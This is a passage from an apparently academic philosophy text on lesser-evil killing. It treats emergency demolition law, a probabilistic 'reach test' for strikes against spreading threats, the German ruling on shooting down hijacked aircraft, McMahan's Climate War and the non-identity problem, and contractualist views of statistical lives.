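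Surocco's building would certainly have burned, but another building that the alcalde ordered blown up during the same fire might have survived, according to the referees who heard the evidence in *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (California Supreme Court, 1850). Its owner sued the city rather than Geary personally and also lost, as the same court confirmed a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*.

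### The Lord Mayor's forty houses

The standard warning about going without such a rule is the Great Fire of London in 1666. Pennsylvania's highest court told the story in *Respublica v. Sparhawk* (1788), when an owner wanted compensation for goods that Congress had removed during the Revolutionary War to keep them from the enemy. In the court's version, half the city burned because the Lord Mayor, afraid of being liable for trespass, would not pull down forty wooden houses or let anyone remove absent lawyers' furniture from the Temple.

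It is doubtful that London burned in 1666 because the Lord Mayor was slow to pull down houses. Samuel Pepys, a naval official who kept a diary, met him in the street on the first day of the fire and gave him the king's order to demolish. Pepys recorded in *Sunday 2 September 1666* that the Lord Mayor, exhausted, replied that he was already having buildings demolished, but that the flames kept outrunning the work. Pepys also saw burning flakes set light to houses five or six doors away, so a narrow gap would have achieved little. Lee (2015), in *Emergency Takings*, cites the legal scholar Derek Muller, who concludes from the diary that earlier demolition would not have saved the city. The Lord Mayor may still have hesitated in the first few hours. According to a reader's note on the diary's website, he refused that night to order demolitions without the owners' consent.

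The part about the furniture seems to concern different people. The Inner Temple Library's *The Great Fire of London* (2019) quotes a passage by Lord Clarendon, whose history was the Pennsylvania court's source. In it, the benchers, the senior lawyers who ran the Temple, reportedly refused to let anyone remove their absent colleagues' goods because it was illegal to break into a man's chambers.

### Who pays the owner

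The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. This applies even in an emergency, if the government seizes a building and uses it. But courts have repeatedly held that if the government destroys the building to deal with the emergency, it owes nothing, although the owner has lost just as much. Lee thinks the main arguments for this rule fail.

The story about the Lord Mayor supports one of them, that officials who might have to pay will wait too long. Lee agrees that officials would wait too long if they had to pay out of their own pockets, since a single warehouse could bankrupt them. But the question now is whether the government should pay. When the government builds a road, the usual view is that having to pay owners usefully discourages it from taking too much, and Lee sees no evidence that governments are naturally more reluctant to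 destroy property in a fire. A mayor might even be more willing to demolish a house if compensation would keep its owner from ending up destitute.

Another argument is that the fire, not the government, is responsible for the loss. Lee replies that the fire made the demolition necessary only because there were other buildings worth protecting, so their owners share the responsibility. And if the demolition were simply part of the fire, the owner of the condemned building would be entitled to fight off the demolition crew as he would the flames.

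The final argument is that the building would have burned anyway. Lee agrees that the owner of a doomed building is owed nothing, but rejects the usual explanation that the government did not cause the loss. The government obviously did cause it. If inevitable later destruction meant otherwise, nobody would be liable for smashing a vase, since the universe will end some day. Lee's explanation is that a house with a few minutes left is worth almost nothing, so the damages are about zero. On this view, what matters is how much time the destruction took away.

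Lee would have the government pay for the full loss, or for part of it if a disaster has left the government unable to afford more. Geary's lawyers suggested instead that if anyone had to pay, it should be the people whose buildings the demolition saved. Either proposal fits a lesser-evil justification better than the courts' rule does, because a person whose right is overridden still has a claim to compensation.

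The courts have not settled the matter. In 2020, police in McKinney, Texas, wrecked Vicki Baker's house while trying to force out an armed kidnapper. Everyone agreed that they had acted properly. A jury awarded her nearly $60,000, but an appeals court overturned the award. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Sotomayor (2024), in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, wrote that the Court's older decisions did not resolve it because the destruction of Baker's house was "necessary, but not inevitable".

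### The reach test

Geary had to guess whether the fire would reach Surocco's store, whether it would spread from there, and whether blowing up the store would stop it. The reach test combines guesses of this kind using six quantities:

- K is what the strike destroys.
- D is what the threat would destroy in the same place if nobody struck.
- E is what lies beyond, which would be lost if the threat spread.
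- p is the chance that the threat is real.
- r is its reach, the chance that a real threat spreads beyond the place.
- s is the chance that the strike stops it from spreading.

K, D and E must be in the same unit, such as houses or lives. We also assume that the strike leaves nothing more to lose at the site.

If nobody strikes, there is a probability p of losing D, and then a further probability r of losing E as well. The expected loss is p(D + rE). If somebody strikes, K is lost for certain, and E is lost only if the threat was real, the strike failed and the threat then spread. The expected loss is K + p(1 − s)rE. The strike is better if

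K + p(1 − s)rE < p(D + rE).

Subtracting pD and p(1 − s)rE from both sides leaves

p·s·r·E > K − p·D.

The left side is what the strike is expected to save elsewhere. The right side is the loss it causes at the site, minus what the threat would probably have destroyed there anyway.

For the Lord Mayor's forty houses, K and D are both 40. The historian Archer, in *The Great Fire of London*, puts the number of houses destroyed at 13,200, so E is about 13,000. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the fire will burn the street and a 0.5 chance that demolition will stop it there. Demolition destroys 40 houses, while the expected loss to the fire is 0.9 × 40 = 36, so the extra loss at the site is 4 houses. The expected saving elsewhere is 0.9 × 0.5 × 13,000 × r, or 5,850r. Demolition is therefore worthwhile if r is more than about 0.0007, or roughly one in 1,500.

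Muller's argument that demolition would not have saved London makes little difference to this. If the chance of success was only 0.05, demolition was justified as long as r exceeded about 0.007, and on a windy day after a long drought r was surely far higher. So it was right to pull down houses even though the attempt would probably fail.

For the planet, let K and D be 1 billion people and E be 10 billion. There is a 0.5 chance that the organism is as lethal as feared and a 0.9 chance that the weapon would stop it. The extra loss at the site is 500 million lives, and the expected saving is 4.5 billion × r. The saving exceeds the loss only if r is above about 0.11.

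The planet's threshold is so much higher partly because there are fewer people elsewhere to save relative to its population. London had 325 houses at risk for each one in the street, whereas the ten worlds have only ten people for each inhabitant of the planet. The evidence is also weaker. If p were 0.9 rather than 0.5, the threshold would fall from 0.11 to about 0.012. If p were 0.1, the strike would break even only if ships were certain to carry the organism to all ten worlds (r = 1), and at any lower r it would kill more people than it saved.

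So someone considering a strike should put a lot of effort into finding out whether the threat is real. They can also lower r by quarantine or E by evacuation, and either can make a strike unnecessary. The Climate War raises the separate question of whether E should include people who have not been born yet.

A strike that passes the test lowers expected deaths, but that isn't enough to justify killing people who are not liable. Suppose, arbitrarily, that the strike must save ten lives elsewhere for each extra life it costs at the site. The street case still passes easily, since r need only exceed about 0.007. The planet case fails whatever its reach, because 4.5 billion × r would have to exceed 5 billion.

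### When the threat cannot leave

If r is zero, the left side of the inequality is zero too. The strike can be better only if K is less than p·D, meaning that it kills fewer people than the threat could be expected to kill in the same place. That might be true of a strike on one laboratory, but not of a strike that kills everyone, because no organism can kill more people than there are. Such a strike can at best be as good as not striking, and only if the organism is certain to kill the whole population.

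So destroying a whole inhabited planet never saves lives on balance if the threat cannot leave it, however horrible the organism is and however good the evidence. In practice, people may disagree about where the boundary of "the place" lies. An infection that cannot leave a planet may easily leave a city, so someone deciding whether to destroy the city has to count the rest of the planet in E.

Two other arguments might be made for such a strike. The first is that it could spare the inhabitants a worse death. But that is an argument for mercy killing, which normally depends on what the person wants, and there is time to ask people who are dying slowly. Some would prefer to live out their last weeks, and a weapon that destroys the planet would kill them along with those who would rather die.

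The other is that the strike would protect people who later land there without knowing about the organism. These people would be traveling to the threat, so a warning beacon in orbit would protect most of them without killing anyone. The strike would therefore probably fail the condition of necessity.

### Whether people can be lost anyway

The test subtracts p·D because the threat would probably have destroyed the place anyway. This is hard to dispute for a wooden house about to burn, but it is much less clear that a killer can subtract the deaths his victims already faced.

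The hardest version of this question arose in Germany, where an armed man hijacked a small aircraft on 5 January 2003 and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt. The police evacuated the city centre while two fighter jets followed him. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed once the authorities had met his demand for a telephone call to the United States. This incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to Germany's Aviation Security Act of January 2005. It allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if it was apparently going to be used to kill people and nothing else would stop it. The air force first had to try warning and rerouting the aircraft.

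Six people who often flew challenged the Act, and the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the provision down. This was partly because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief, and required a decision by the whole government rather than one minister. But the Court also held that the state may not deliberately kill innocent people aboard, whatever the procedure. It reasoned that hijackers already treat the passengers as objects, and that a state that shoots down the plane to save others does the same. This violates both the passengers' right to life and the human dignity that the constitution protects.

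The Court called it an "entirely preposterous fiction" that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane. It also rejected the claim that hostages become part of the weapon, because this treats people as part of a thing. It accepted that the state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

The Court rejected the argument that the passengers "are doomed anyway" for two reasons. Each life has the same protection however long it will last, and it would usually be impossible to establish that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the Court that interceptors can approach a suspicious aircraft only to a limited extent, and that judgments about the hijackers' motives generally remain speculative until the end. The cabin crews' association added that the situation on board could change within seconds. The Court noted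 that on 11 September the fourth plane may have come down because passengers intervened.

The Court saw no such objection to shooting down a plane with only attackers aboard. They have brought the danger about, they can end it at any time by giving up, and holding them to the consequences of their own choices treats them as responsible people. This is very close to what philosophers mean by liability. (The whole provision was void all the same, because of the problem about powers.)

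### Replies to the Court

The judgment's language comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that we must never treat a person merely as a means. A post on the philosophy blog Crooked Timber, *Kant and shooting down hijacked airliners*, calls the Kantians who defended the ruling on television "slightly unhinged", since the passengers would die within minutes anyway and shooting down the plane would save many people on the ground.

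The arithmetic favours shooting. With 100 hostages on the plane, 1,000 people in the target building, and p and s both 0.9, r has to exceed only about 0.012. If the hostages' expected deaths are not subtracted, the threshold rises to about 0.12, which r would still easily exceed for a plane heading for a tower. The case for shooting therefore hardly needs the claim that the passengers are doomed, and the dispute is about whether the state may kill them at all.

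The Court's weakest claim is that the passengers "are killed as a means to save others." The missile would work just as well if every seat were empty. The passengers are more like the workman on the side track in the trolley case, whose presence isn't needed to save the others, than like a patient whom a surgeon kills for his organs. Anyone who thinks it permissible to divert the trolley needs some further reason to condemn shooting down the plane.

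The Court's account of the state's duties provides a better reason. The state must protect both the passengers and the people on the ground, and by shooting down the plane it would attack some of the people it must protect. Hörnle's *Hijacked Airplanes* (2007) starts from the same conflict and reaches the opposite conclusion. Hörnle argues that a private person who shot down the plane would commit a wrong, though the law should excuse it. For state officials, however, the passengers' right not to be killed conflicts with the right of the people on the ground to be protected. Hörnle thinks that appeals to rights cannot resolve this conflict, so officials may save the greater number. The Court holds that the right not to be killed limits what the state may do to protect anyone, so it sees no deadlock between the two rights.

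Another reply is that most people, if they chose a rule before knowing where they would be during a hijacking, would presumably allow the shooting, since it improves everyone's chances of survival. The Court was right that passengers do not agree to this when they board, but that does not show that the rule is unfair to them. This argument is fairly good for airliners, because the people who fly and the people who work in towers are largely the same. It is much weaker for planets, because someone born on the infected planet was never going to be one of the ten billion, and so could only lose from a rule that sacrifices small worlds for large ones.

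The Court seems right that a person with ten minutes to live still has a right not to be killed, since shooting a dying man is murder. But it doesn't follow that his ten minutes count as much as someone else's forty years when a killing has to be justified as a lesser evil. Lee's explanation of why the owner of a burning house gets no compensation applies here too, except that ten minutes of life are worth more than ten minutes of a burning house, because passengers may have time to call home or break into the cockpit.

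The argument gets weaker as the remaining time gets longer. Passengers on a hijacked plane have minutes left, while the inhabitants of an infected planet may have years. Suppose that each person there, and on the ten worlds, has forty years left, and that the organism takes ten years to kill. A strike then takes forty years from each inhabitant, compared with thirty for the organism. Measured in years of life, K is 40 billion, D is 30 billion and E is 300 billion. With p and s as before, r must exceed about 0.19 rather than 0.11. If the threat is contained, striking can no longer even tie with not striking, because it takes ten good years from everyone without any benefit.

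During those ten years someone might also find a cure. The Court's point about uncertainty therefore applies more strongly to a slow disease than to a hijacking, although a slow disease leaves more time to gather evidence.

Some people had argued that individuals must give up their lives when this is the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. The Court said it did not need to decide whether such a duty exists, because a hijacker who crashes a plane into a building does not threaten the existence of the state. An organism that could empty ten worlds would threaten it, so the question the Court left open matters for threats of that size.

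## The Climate War: killing now for people not yet born

The reach test counts everyone a threat would kill beyond the place where it starts, whenever they live. In *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, McMahan describes a war that challenges this way of counting, because the war would protect only people who would not be born for decades.

Suppose governments have worked out how to prevent catastrophic climate change a hundred years from now, and every state but one has agreed to do it. The state that refuses is so large and industrialised that the others will fail without it. Nobody has weapons of mass destruction, so some of the cooperating states could almost certainly force it to cut its emissions by going to war. The war would be long. The attacking states would have to kill a great many of its soldiers and, as a side effect, kill or injure even more of its civilians,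 and they would suffer about as much harm themselves.

McMahan calls this the Climate War. He stipulates that it would prevent just enough death and injury to be proportionate if the people it protected would exist whether or not anyone fought. But cutting emissions that quickly would change who is born, and for simplicity McMahan supposes that a century later the populations with and without the war would share no members. He uses "climate-change people" for those who will suffer if there is no war, and "stable-climate people" for those who would live in their place if there is one.

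Suppose a woman among the climate-change people dies in a flood at thirty. Like the short-lived child Clare has by not waiting, she exists only because of the choice that leads to her early death, in her case the choice not to fight. McMahan assumes that most of these lives would be worth living, because most people in extreme deprivation, now and in the past, have struggled to stay alive. So the failure to fight is not worse for her, and may even be good for her on balance. The non-identity problem is to explain what is wrong with causing the flood, or what reason anyone has to prevent it.

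McMahan argues that this problem does not depend on our ignorance of who the victims will be. Even if we had a list of everyone who would drown, each person on it would still owe her existence to the emissions that led to her death. He is replying to Henry Shue, who writes on climate change and human rights and says in a footnote that "our current lack of knowledge of particular identities" makes no difference to what we ought to do.

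### Whether the victims have a complaint

Shue also holds that future people, whoever they turn out to be, will have human rights that climate change will violate. McMahan considers two kinds of right that might explain the wrong, and thinks neither does.

One possible right is a right to some minimum level of well-being. Five or six centuries ago most people led short lives, full of disease, violence and the struggle for food, and the climate-change people would probably live no worse than that. It is hard to believe that medieval parents violated their children's rights by having them. The minimum could depend on what is possible at the time, in which case those parents violated no rights. But then the climate-change people have no right to more than their own conditions allow, because those particular people could not have lived in better ones.

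The other is the right not to be killed, which McMahan tests with three cases about pills.

In the thought experiment Poisonous Cure, you will need a heart transplant in five years, and you find an unconscious stranger with your rare tissue type. He will die unless you give him a costly pill, which you have no duty to give away. The pill will save him now but poison him in five years, when you can use his heart. He has a right not to be killed, he cannot consent, and your motives are entirely selfish. McMahan thinks you may give him the pill anyway, because it is his only way of getting those five years.

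In Fertility Pill, a woman can have a child only by taking a pill that will kill the child at sixty. Taking it also seems permissible, since the pill takes away no life that the child could otherwise have had. McMahan concludes that the right not to be killed does not cover acts without which the victim would never have lived, a limit we rarely need to mention.

In Pleasure Pill, a couple take a pill to enhance sex, knowing that it will probably cause any child they conceive to die at sixty. Because they wait a few hours for it to work, a different sperm fertilises the egg, and they have a different child from the one they would have had. This is wrong. But if the child's right not to be killed made it wrong, taking the pill in Fertility Pill would be wrong too, since the child there is in exactly the same position. The only difference that matters is that the couple in Pleasure Pill could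 easily have had another child who would live longer.

One can accept the argument and still hold that the pill kills the child and that being killed is a harm. Someone who wants to keep the explanation by rights must therefore either condemn the woman in Fertility Pill or find something that the couple in Pleasure Pill do to their child that she does not do to hers. Condemning her has an ugly consequence. If climate change had become unavoidable, and causing it violated the rights of everyone it killed, we would have a strong reason to have no descendants, to avoid wronging them. McMahan thinks we would have no such reason, as long as their lives were worth living and nobody better off could live instead.

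### Worse-off people instead of better-off ones

On McMahan's own account, causing climate change is wrong because it brings worse-off people into existence when different, better-off people could have existed. He does not think it is more wrong because we would also cause the conditions that make their lives worse.

To show this, McMahan imagines a woman in a closed society where pollution kills everyone by sixty. If she stays, her child will die of the pollution. If she escapes, the journey will damage her fertility, and she will need the pill, which will kill a different child at sixty. He thinks even a slight advantage in leaving would be reason enough to go, although her own act would then cause the child's death.

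Many people would object to this account because, as McMahan notes in a class outline, *Future People, Climate Change, and War*, a reason to create better-off people rather than worse-off ones sounds to them like eugenics. But if there is no such reason, and the victims have no complaint either, it is very hard to say what is wrong with a policy that only harms people a century from now.

### Twenty murders and twenty shorter lives

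The next question is how strong this reason is, and whether it is strong enough to justify killing people. McMahan compares two small cases.

In Twenty Murders, a wrongdoer is about to kill twenty innocent people aged fifty, who would otherwise live to eighty. You can stop him only by killing him, which will also kill an innocent bystander. Most people would accept killing him in this case, and anyone who doesn't can imagine more victims until they do.

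In Twenty Shorter Lives, a wrongdoer is about to do something that will cause twenty people to exist and will kill them at fifty. If he is stopped, twenty different people will exist instead and live to eighty. Again, you can stop him only by killing him and a bystander.

The difference in years lived is six hundred in both cases. But McMahan doubts that preventing the second outcome justifies killing the bystander. He is not sure that it justifies killing even the wrongdoer, who is liable to great harm but perhaps not to death. He asks you to imagine that you are the bystander and that your killer stops to explain. You would probably find preventing twenty murders a more convincing reason for your death than replacing twenty people with twenty others who would live longer.

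The Climate War is closer to Twenty Shorter Lives. McMahan stipulated that it would be just barely proportionate if the same people existed either way, so giving its future victims even one per cent less weight makes it disproportionate. He does not say how much less they count. A war that prevented ten times the necessary minimum would still be proportionate unless each identity-dependent victim counted for less than a tenth of an ordinary one. McMahan calls his conclusion tentative and distressing, and says he would be happy to be proved wrong.

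### The No-Difference View

Parfit would have thought it wrong. He held that there is an objection to any act that causes a future person to be badly off, and that this objection is as strong as it would be if the act were worse for that person. On this view, which he called the No-Difference View, the non-identity problem changes the explanation of why we should prevent climate change, as Shue's footnote allows it might, but not how much we should do to prevent it.

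Parfit's best argument for it is an example from *Reasons and Persons*. A health service can afford only one of two programmes. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child, and treat those who have it. The second would test women who are planning to conceive for a different condition that causes the same disability, and tell those who have it to wait two months until it passes. Either programme would result in a thousand children a year being born healthy rather than disabled. The first would prevent the disability in children who were already conceived, while the second would lead to different children being born. Parfit thinks the two programmes are equally worthwhile, and most people find it hard to say why a health minister should prefer the first.

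The philosopher Caspar Hare offers another route to a similar conclusion in *The Ethics of Morphing* (2009) and a later book, *The Limits of Kindness*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hare starts from the idea that a minimally decent person has some reason to prefer that somebody's life go better. A long chain of possible people connects any two possible people, each only trivially different from the last. Suppose the person at one end would live to fifty, the person at the other end would live to eighty, and each person along the chain would live slightly longer than the one before. Each change seems too small to make someone a different person, so a kind observer would prefer the longer life at every step. By the end of the chain, the observer prefers the eighty-year life of one person to the fifty-year life of another.

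If each small gain counts in full, this preference should be as strong as for one person who gained all thirty years. A critic can say that one person stops and another begins somewhere along the chain, and that kindness gives no reason to take that step. But it would be strange if a few genes made so much difference.

McMahan finds the No-Difference View compelling when he thinks about climate change but unbelievable when he thinks about killing. His most direct argument against it compares two acts. In the first, you cause someone to exist who will live only to fifty, instead of a different person who would have lived to eighty. In the second, you kill a fifty-year-old who would otherwise have lived to eighty. He thinks the No-Difference View implies that your reasons against the two acts are equally strong, which almost nobody believes.

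A defender can answer that McMahan has changed two things at once. The murder victim would exist whatever the killer did, unlike the people in Twenty Shorter Lives, and he is also already alive. Parfit's claim concerns only whether the same people would exist either way. A better comparison is a wrongdoer who contaminates a town's water so that twenty particular children, whom their parents will conceive next year whatever happens, die at fifty. This seems closer in badness to Twenty Shorter Lives than murder does. But the defender then has to explain why poisoning someone before birth is less bad than shooting him at fifty, when either act kills a fifty-year-old with thirty good years ahead of him. If it isn't less bad, McMahan's comparison stands. He also reports a difference in the Climate War itself, where none of the beneficiaries is alive yet in either version.

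The dispute comes down to three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The objection to shortening lives is equally strong whether or not the same people would otherwise have existed.
2. Preventing twenty murders can justify killing a bystander when preventing twenty shorter lives would not.
3. The stronger the objection to a harm, the more killing of bystanders its prevention can justify, and equal objections justify equal amounts.

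Parfit and Shue have to reject the second claim, so they must tell the bystander that her complaint is no stronger in one case than in the other. McMahan rejects the first claim, so he must say that the health minister should prefer the first programme, at least slightly. Someone could instead reject the third claim, and hold that a bystander's death can be justified only by appeal to somebody who has a claim to be protected. Causing climate change would then be as bad as Parfit thinks, but nobody could justifiably kill bystanders to stop it. This position is attractive for the Climate War, but anyone who holds it must explain why an equally serious wrong should justify less force merely because it has no victim who can complain. Bowen and Goodrich reject a similar restriction on liability.

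### Whole wars and single acts

Michael Otsuka, who also rejects the No-Difference View, has tried to restore the full strength of the objection to climate change. He points out that one person's driving and heating have little effect on who exists over the next hundred years. The harm therefore falls mostly on people who would exist anyway, and they can complain. He cites John Broome's estimate that the lifetime emissions of one person in a rich country shorten other people's lives by about four months in total. McMahan replies that if those four months are spread over ten billion people, each loses about a thousandth of a second. Serious harm comes from large policies, which also change who exists.

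War has the same structure. McMahan credits Patrick Tomlin with the point that the non-identity problem always affects whether starting a war is proportionate, but may often not affect whether particular acts within it are. The Climate War as a whole would determine who is alive in a century. A single air raid on a power station, in a war already under way, would have much less effect on who exists. The raid might therefore protect people who would exist with or without it, and their protection would count in full.

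That raises the odd possibility that every raid in a war could be proportionate even though the war as a whole was not. A general who judged each raid separately would then never find a reason to stop. Unless there is some error in the accounting, it makes sense to judge the decision to fight by its total effects, and to permit a proportionate raid only if the war itself is justified.

In *Preventive Environmental Wars* (Journal of Military Ethics, 2019), Betz argues that there is already a just cause for such a war. If an armed attack threatened harms of the same kind and scale as climate change, nobody would doubt that the victims could resist it by force. Betz thinks this holds even if the non-identity problem means the cause can't rest on future people's rights. Betz also thinks the evidence is good enough, because most climate scientists agree that warming is under way and is likely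 to become seriously dangerous. Israel's case against Osirak depended on predicting one man's intentions. The physics of warming is easier to predict, although future emissions still depend on politics.

Betz nonetheless concludes that such a war would probably be unjustified, because it would be counterproductive and would harm many people who are not liable. Betz adds that no country has yet cut its own emissions enough to be in a position to coerce others. A country would not need a perfect record to do so, just as a flawed but reasonably just state might intervene to stop a massacre elsewhere. Peaceful remedies should come first, followed by "soft war" and limited force, and only if those fail might war be a necessary evil. Betz's and McMahan's positions are compatible, because a harm can be grave enough to give a just cause while its victims count for too little, in McMahan's view, to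 make the war proportionate.

### Whether a statistical death counts for less

The people in the climate case are unusual because their existence depends on the policy. Far more often, a policy protects people who will exist anyway, and we do not know which of them it will save. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, writing about AIDS budgets, argue that a statistical life is as real as an identified one, so health services should favour prevention if it saves more lives than treatment. The philosopher Johann Frick disputes this in *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*.

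Frick works within contractualism, the theory that an act is right if nobody affected by it could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Contractualists compare individual complaints one by one and do not add them up. Frick measures each complaint by a person's prospects before the act. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) describes Frick's example of a trapped miner, Jones, who will die unless a company spends a large sum on rescuing him. The same money would reduce each of a hundred other miners' risk of a fatal accident from three per cent to one per cent, saving two lives on average. Frick thinks the company should rescue Jones, because he would otherwise lose his life, while each of the others would miss only a two-point reduction in risk.

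The principle could be used to decide whether to strike the infected planet. On the earlier figures, the organism has a 0.5 chance of being lethal and the weapon has a 0.9 chance of stopping it. The strike raises each inhabitant's probability of death from 0.5 to 1, and lowers that of each person on the ten worlds by 0.45 × r, which is at most 0.45. Each inhabitant therefore has a stronger complaint than anyone the strike would protect, whatever the value of r and however many billions live on the other worlds. If the organism had a 0.9 chance of being lethal, the strike would raise each inhabitant's probability of death by only 0.1, and the people elsewhere would have the stronger complaint once r exceeded about 0.12. These comparisons leave out that the strike would kill the inhabitants and the organism might not, which makes their complaint stronger.

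Frick admits that the principle goes too far when the numbers are large. If rescuing Jones meant that twenty of a thousand other miners would be expected to die, it might be right to let Jones die. Frick thinks contractualists should then also consider the total loss of life. Rüger finds this ad hoc, since it lets contractualists set their theory aside wherever it gives the wrong answer.

Rüger's main objection is more damaging. A villain holds twenty-six hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one weak box, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other twenty-five, their thicker glass means those hostages will survive with slight but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, a contractualist has to spare Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a one in twenty-six chance of being in the weak box,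 and on Rüger's figures each has slightly better prospects if the villain shoots at that box, 9.62 against 9.52 on a scale where ten is full health. So Frick's theory would have you let one person die to save the others from scars, simply because you cannot see who that person is.

If that were right, a government could make a killing easier to justify by deliberately not finding out whom it would kill. A better view is that not knowing a victim's name does not reduce the victim's claim. Frick's miners case does show that a small risk to someone differs from certain death, but this holds whether or not we know anyone's name. Tomi Francis also objects that views like Frick's give implausible priority to identified victims, and argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than the certainty of the same harm to a few. Daniels first thought that identification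 could not matter, but came to believe that reasonable people can disagree about it.

Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, considers whether we can similarly escape responsibility for not giving to charity by consoling ourselves that no particular person is worse off for it. That would be poor consolation in the planet's case, because fewer inhabitants of the ten worlds would have died if the weapon had been used, even if nobody can say which ones it would have saved.

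A more plausible distinction is between people who certainly exist and people who may not. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares two acts that are equally likely to kill someone. One is firing a revolver at a person with one of its six chambers loaded, and the other is destroying a sealed box that has a one in six chance of containing somebody. Zameska thinks a contractualist forced to choose should destroy the box, because there may be nobody in it to whom the choice needs justifying, while there is certainly somebody in front of the gun.

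This would favour the planet's inhabitants over possible strangers on unsurveyed worlds. But as Zameska admits, the argument seems to give the same answer if the box may contain a hundred people instead of one, even though destroying it would then be expected to kill a hundred times as many. Zameska treats that as a general problem for contractualism. It is also a good reason to give existing people at most a small priority of this kind, perhaps only enough to break a tie.

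### Distance in time and space

At the five per cent discount rate that Parfit rejects, one death now would count for as much as about 131 deaths a century from now, and almost no Climate War could be proportionate. Economists have some good reasons to discount money, since people in the future may be richer and a pound may be worth less to them. These reasons do not apply to lives, because being killed is no less bad for a rich person than for a poor one.

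Doubt about whether a distant harm will happen belongs in the estimates of p and r. If the planners of a strike lower r because the ships may never fly, and then also discount the victims by five per cent a year for uncertainty, they count the same doubt twice.

Distance in space seems to matter even less. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that a starving stranger ten thousand miles away has as strong a claim to our help as a neighbour's child. People who reject this usually appeal to relationships rather than distance, and think a government owes more to its own citizens. They may be right about whom to help, but a father who is allowed to rescue his own child before two strangers is not allowed to kill a stranger to get his child a kidney. Similarly, if the government of one of the ten worlds controls the weapon, its duty to its own people gives it a reason to spend more on protecting them, but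 much less of a reason to kill foreigners.

### The strike also decides who will exist

The people who order a strike also change the future in ways they mostly cannot predict. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) shows how awkward this is for anyone who thinks that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Suppose you drive to the supermarket to buy milk and slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. Since a few milliseconds can determine which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, there is a fair chance that someone will be born who otherwise would not have been. That person will affect other births. Eventually many of the people alive will exist because you went out for milk, and some of them will kill others in car crashes. Some people who would have killed someone will never be born. You have no idea whether you have caused more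 deaths than you have prevented.

If harms and benefits weighed equally, these effects would roughly cancel out. But most people who reject consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, think the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to benefit someone else. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice that earn you a dollar when you roll them, and are about as likely to kill someone as to save someone's life. Most non-consequentialists would say you should not roll. But every trip to the shops is like rolling the dice, so they ought to say you should stay at home and do as little as possible.

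MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd, and use it against the usual asymmetry between harms and benefits. They consider several ways out:

- You might ignore effects that nobody can foresee because each is so unlikely. They reply that a probability too small to matter for one death could matter for a million.
- You might say that harm done through other people's free choices is not yours. But an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator surely shares in the killing.
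- You might say that the trip leaves nobody worse off in expectation, since each person is as likely to benefit as to suffer. They answer with an automated ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more patients. Everyone in town may be safer with it, but they think that the town may not use it.

The third way out looks stronger than they allow. The ambulance is programmed to kill in a situation its buyers can foresee, whereas nobody can say in advance how a trip for milk would kill someone. People who accept Frick's view of risk may also be willing to buy the ambulance. But this defence doesn't help the people who fire the weapon, because they know the planet's inhabitants will be worse off.

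Another possible reply uses the non-identity problem. Perhaps few of the people harmed by your trip would have existed without it. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that the new drivers exist because of your trip, but most of the pedestrians they hit would have existed anyway. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected exists only because of the act. In the Climate War this happens much sooner, because governments change everybody's life at once.

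The argument gives no reason to prefer a blockade or a vaccine to the strike, since either of those would also change who is born and who kills whom. If unpredictable effects ruled out the strike, they would rule out every alternative except doing nothing. The strike's foreseeable effects, however, belong in K. These include famine on worlds that depended on the planet's trade, and lasting genetic damage to later generations, which McMahan says resulted from the atomic bombing of Japan and the American use of the defoliant Agent Orange in Vietnam. Some of the victims would exist only because of the strike, so whatever reduction applies to the organism's identity-dependent victims has to apply to them too.

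MacAskill and Mogensen's solution is to act for the sake of the very long-term future. Someone working to prevent a pandemic or climate change has a reason to expect good long-run effects, so the harms and benefits no longer look evenly balanced. But nearly everything we do would then have to serve that aim. Worryingly, a strike to save ten worlds would serve it very directly. If long-run effects outweigh almost everything foreseeable in the near term, they may also outweigh the deaths of everyone on the target planet. Anyone who adopts this solution to paralysis therefore needs a separate limit on whom we may kill for the future. The case about space settlements covers how far very large future populations can justify risks or harms to people now.

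### Who the organism's victims would be

The Climate War is a pure case because McMahan sets aside everyone who is alive now. In reality, climate change also kills people who would exist whatever we did, and so does a threat that spreads between worlds. Someone already living in its path when the ship lands is an ordinary victim, because she would have lived longer if the weapon had been fired. Her claim is as strong as that of anyone on the planet who dies of the organism.

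On worlds with no contact with the planet, such as the unsurveyed ones, the same is true of everyone conceived before the ship lands. On worlds that trade and intermarry with the planet, the changes begin when the weapon fires, so many of the younger people alive when the ship arrives may already be identity-dependent.

If the organism kills everyone within a few years of landing, all its victims are people who would have existed anyway, and the question about their missing descendants is close to the one the Babyeaters will raise. If it instead shortens lives for centuries, most of its victims will be people who would never have existed without it.

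Take again a planet of one billion people, all of whom the weapon would kill. This time the ten worlds have good hospitals, so the organism would kill one billion people there in the first wave and another nine billion over the following three centuries. Let w be the weight of each later death compared with an ordinary one. The number of deaths elsewhere, E, becomes 1 billion + w × 9 billion, and with the earlier values of p and s the reach test gives these thresholds:

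| Weight of a later death (w) | Strike reduces weighted deaths if r exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 (No-Difference View) | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 0 | never |

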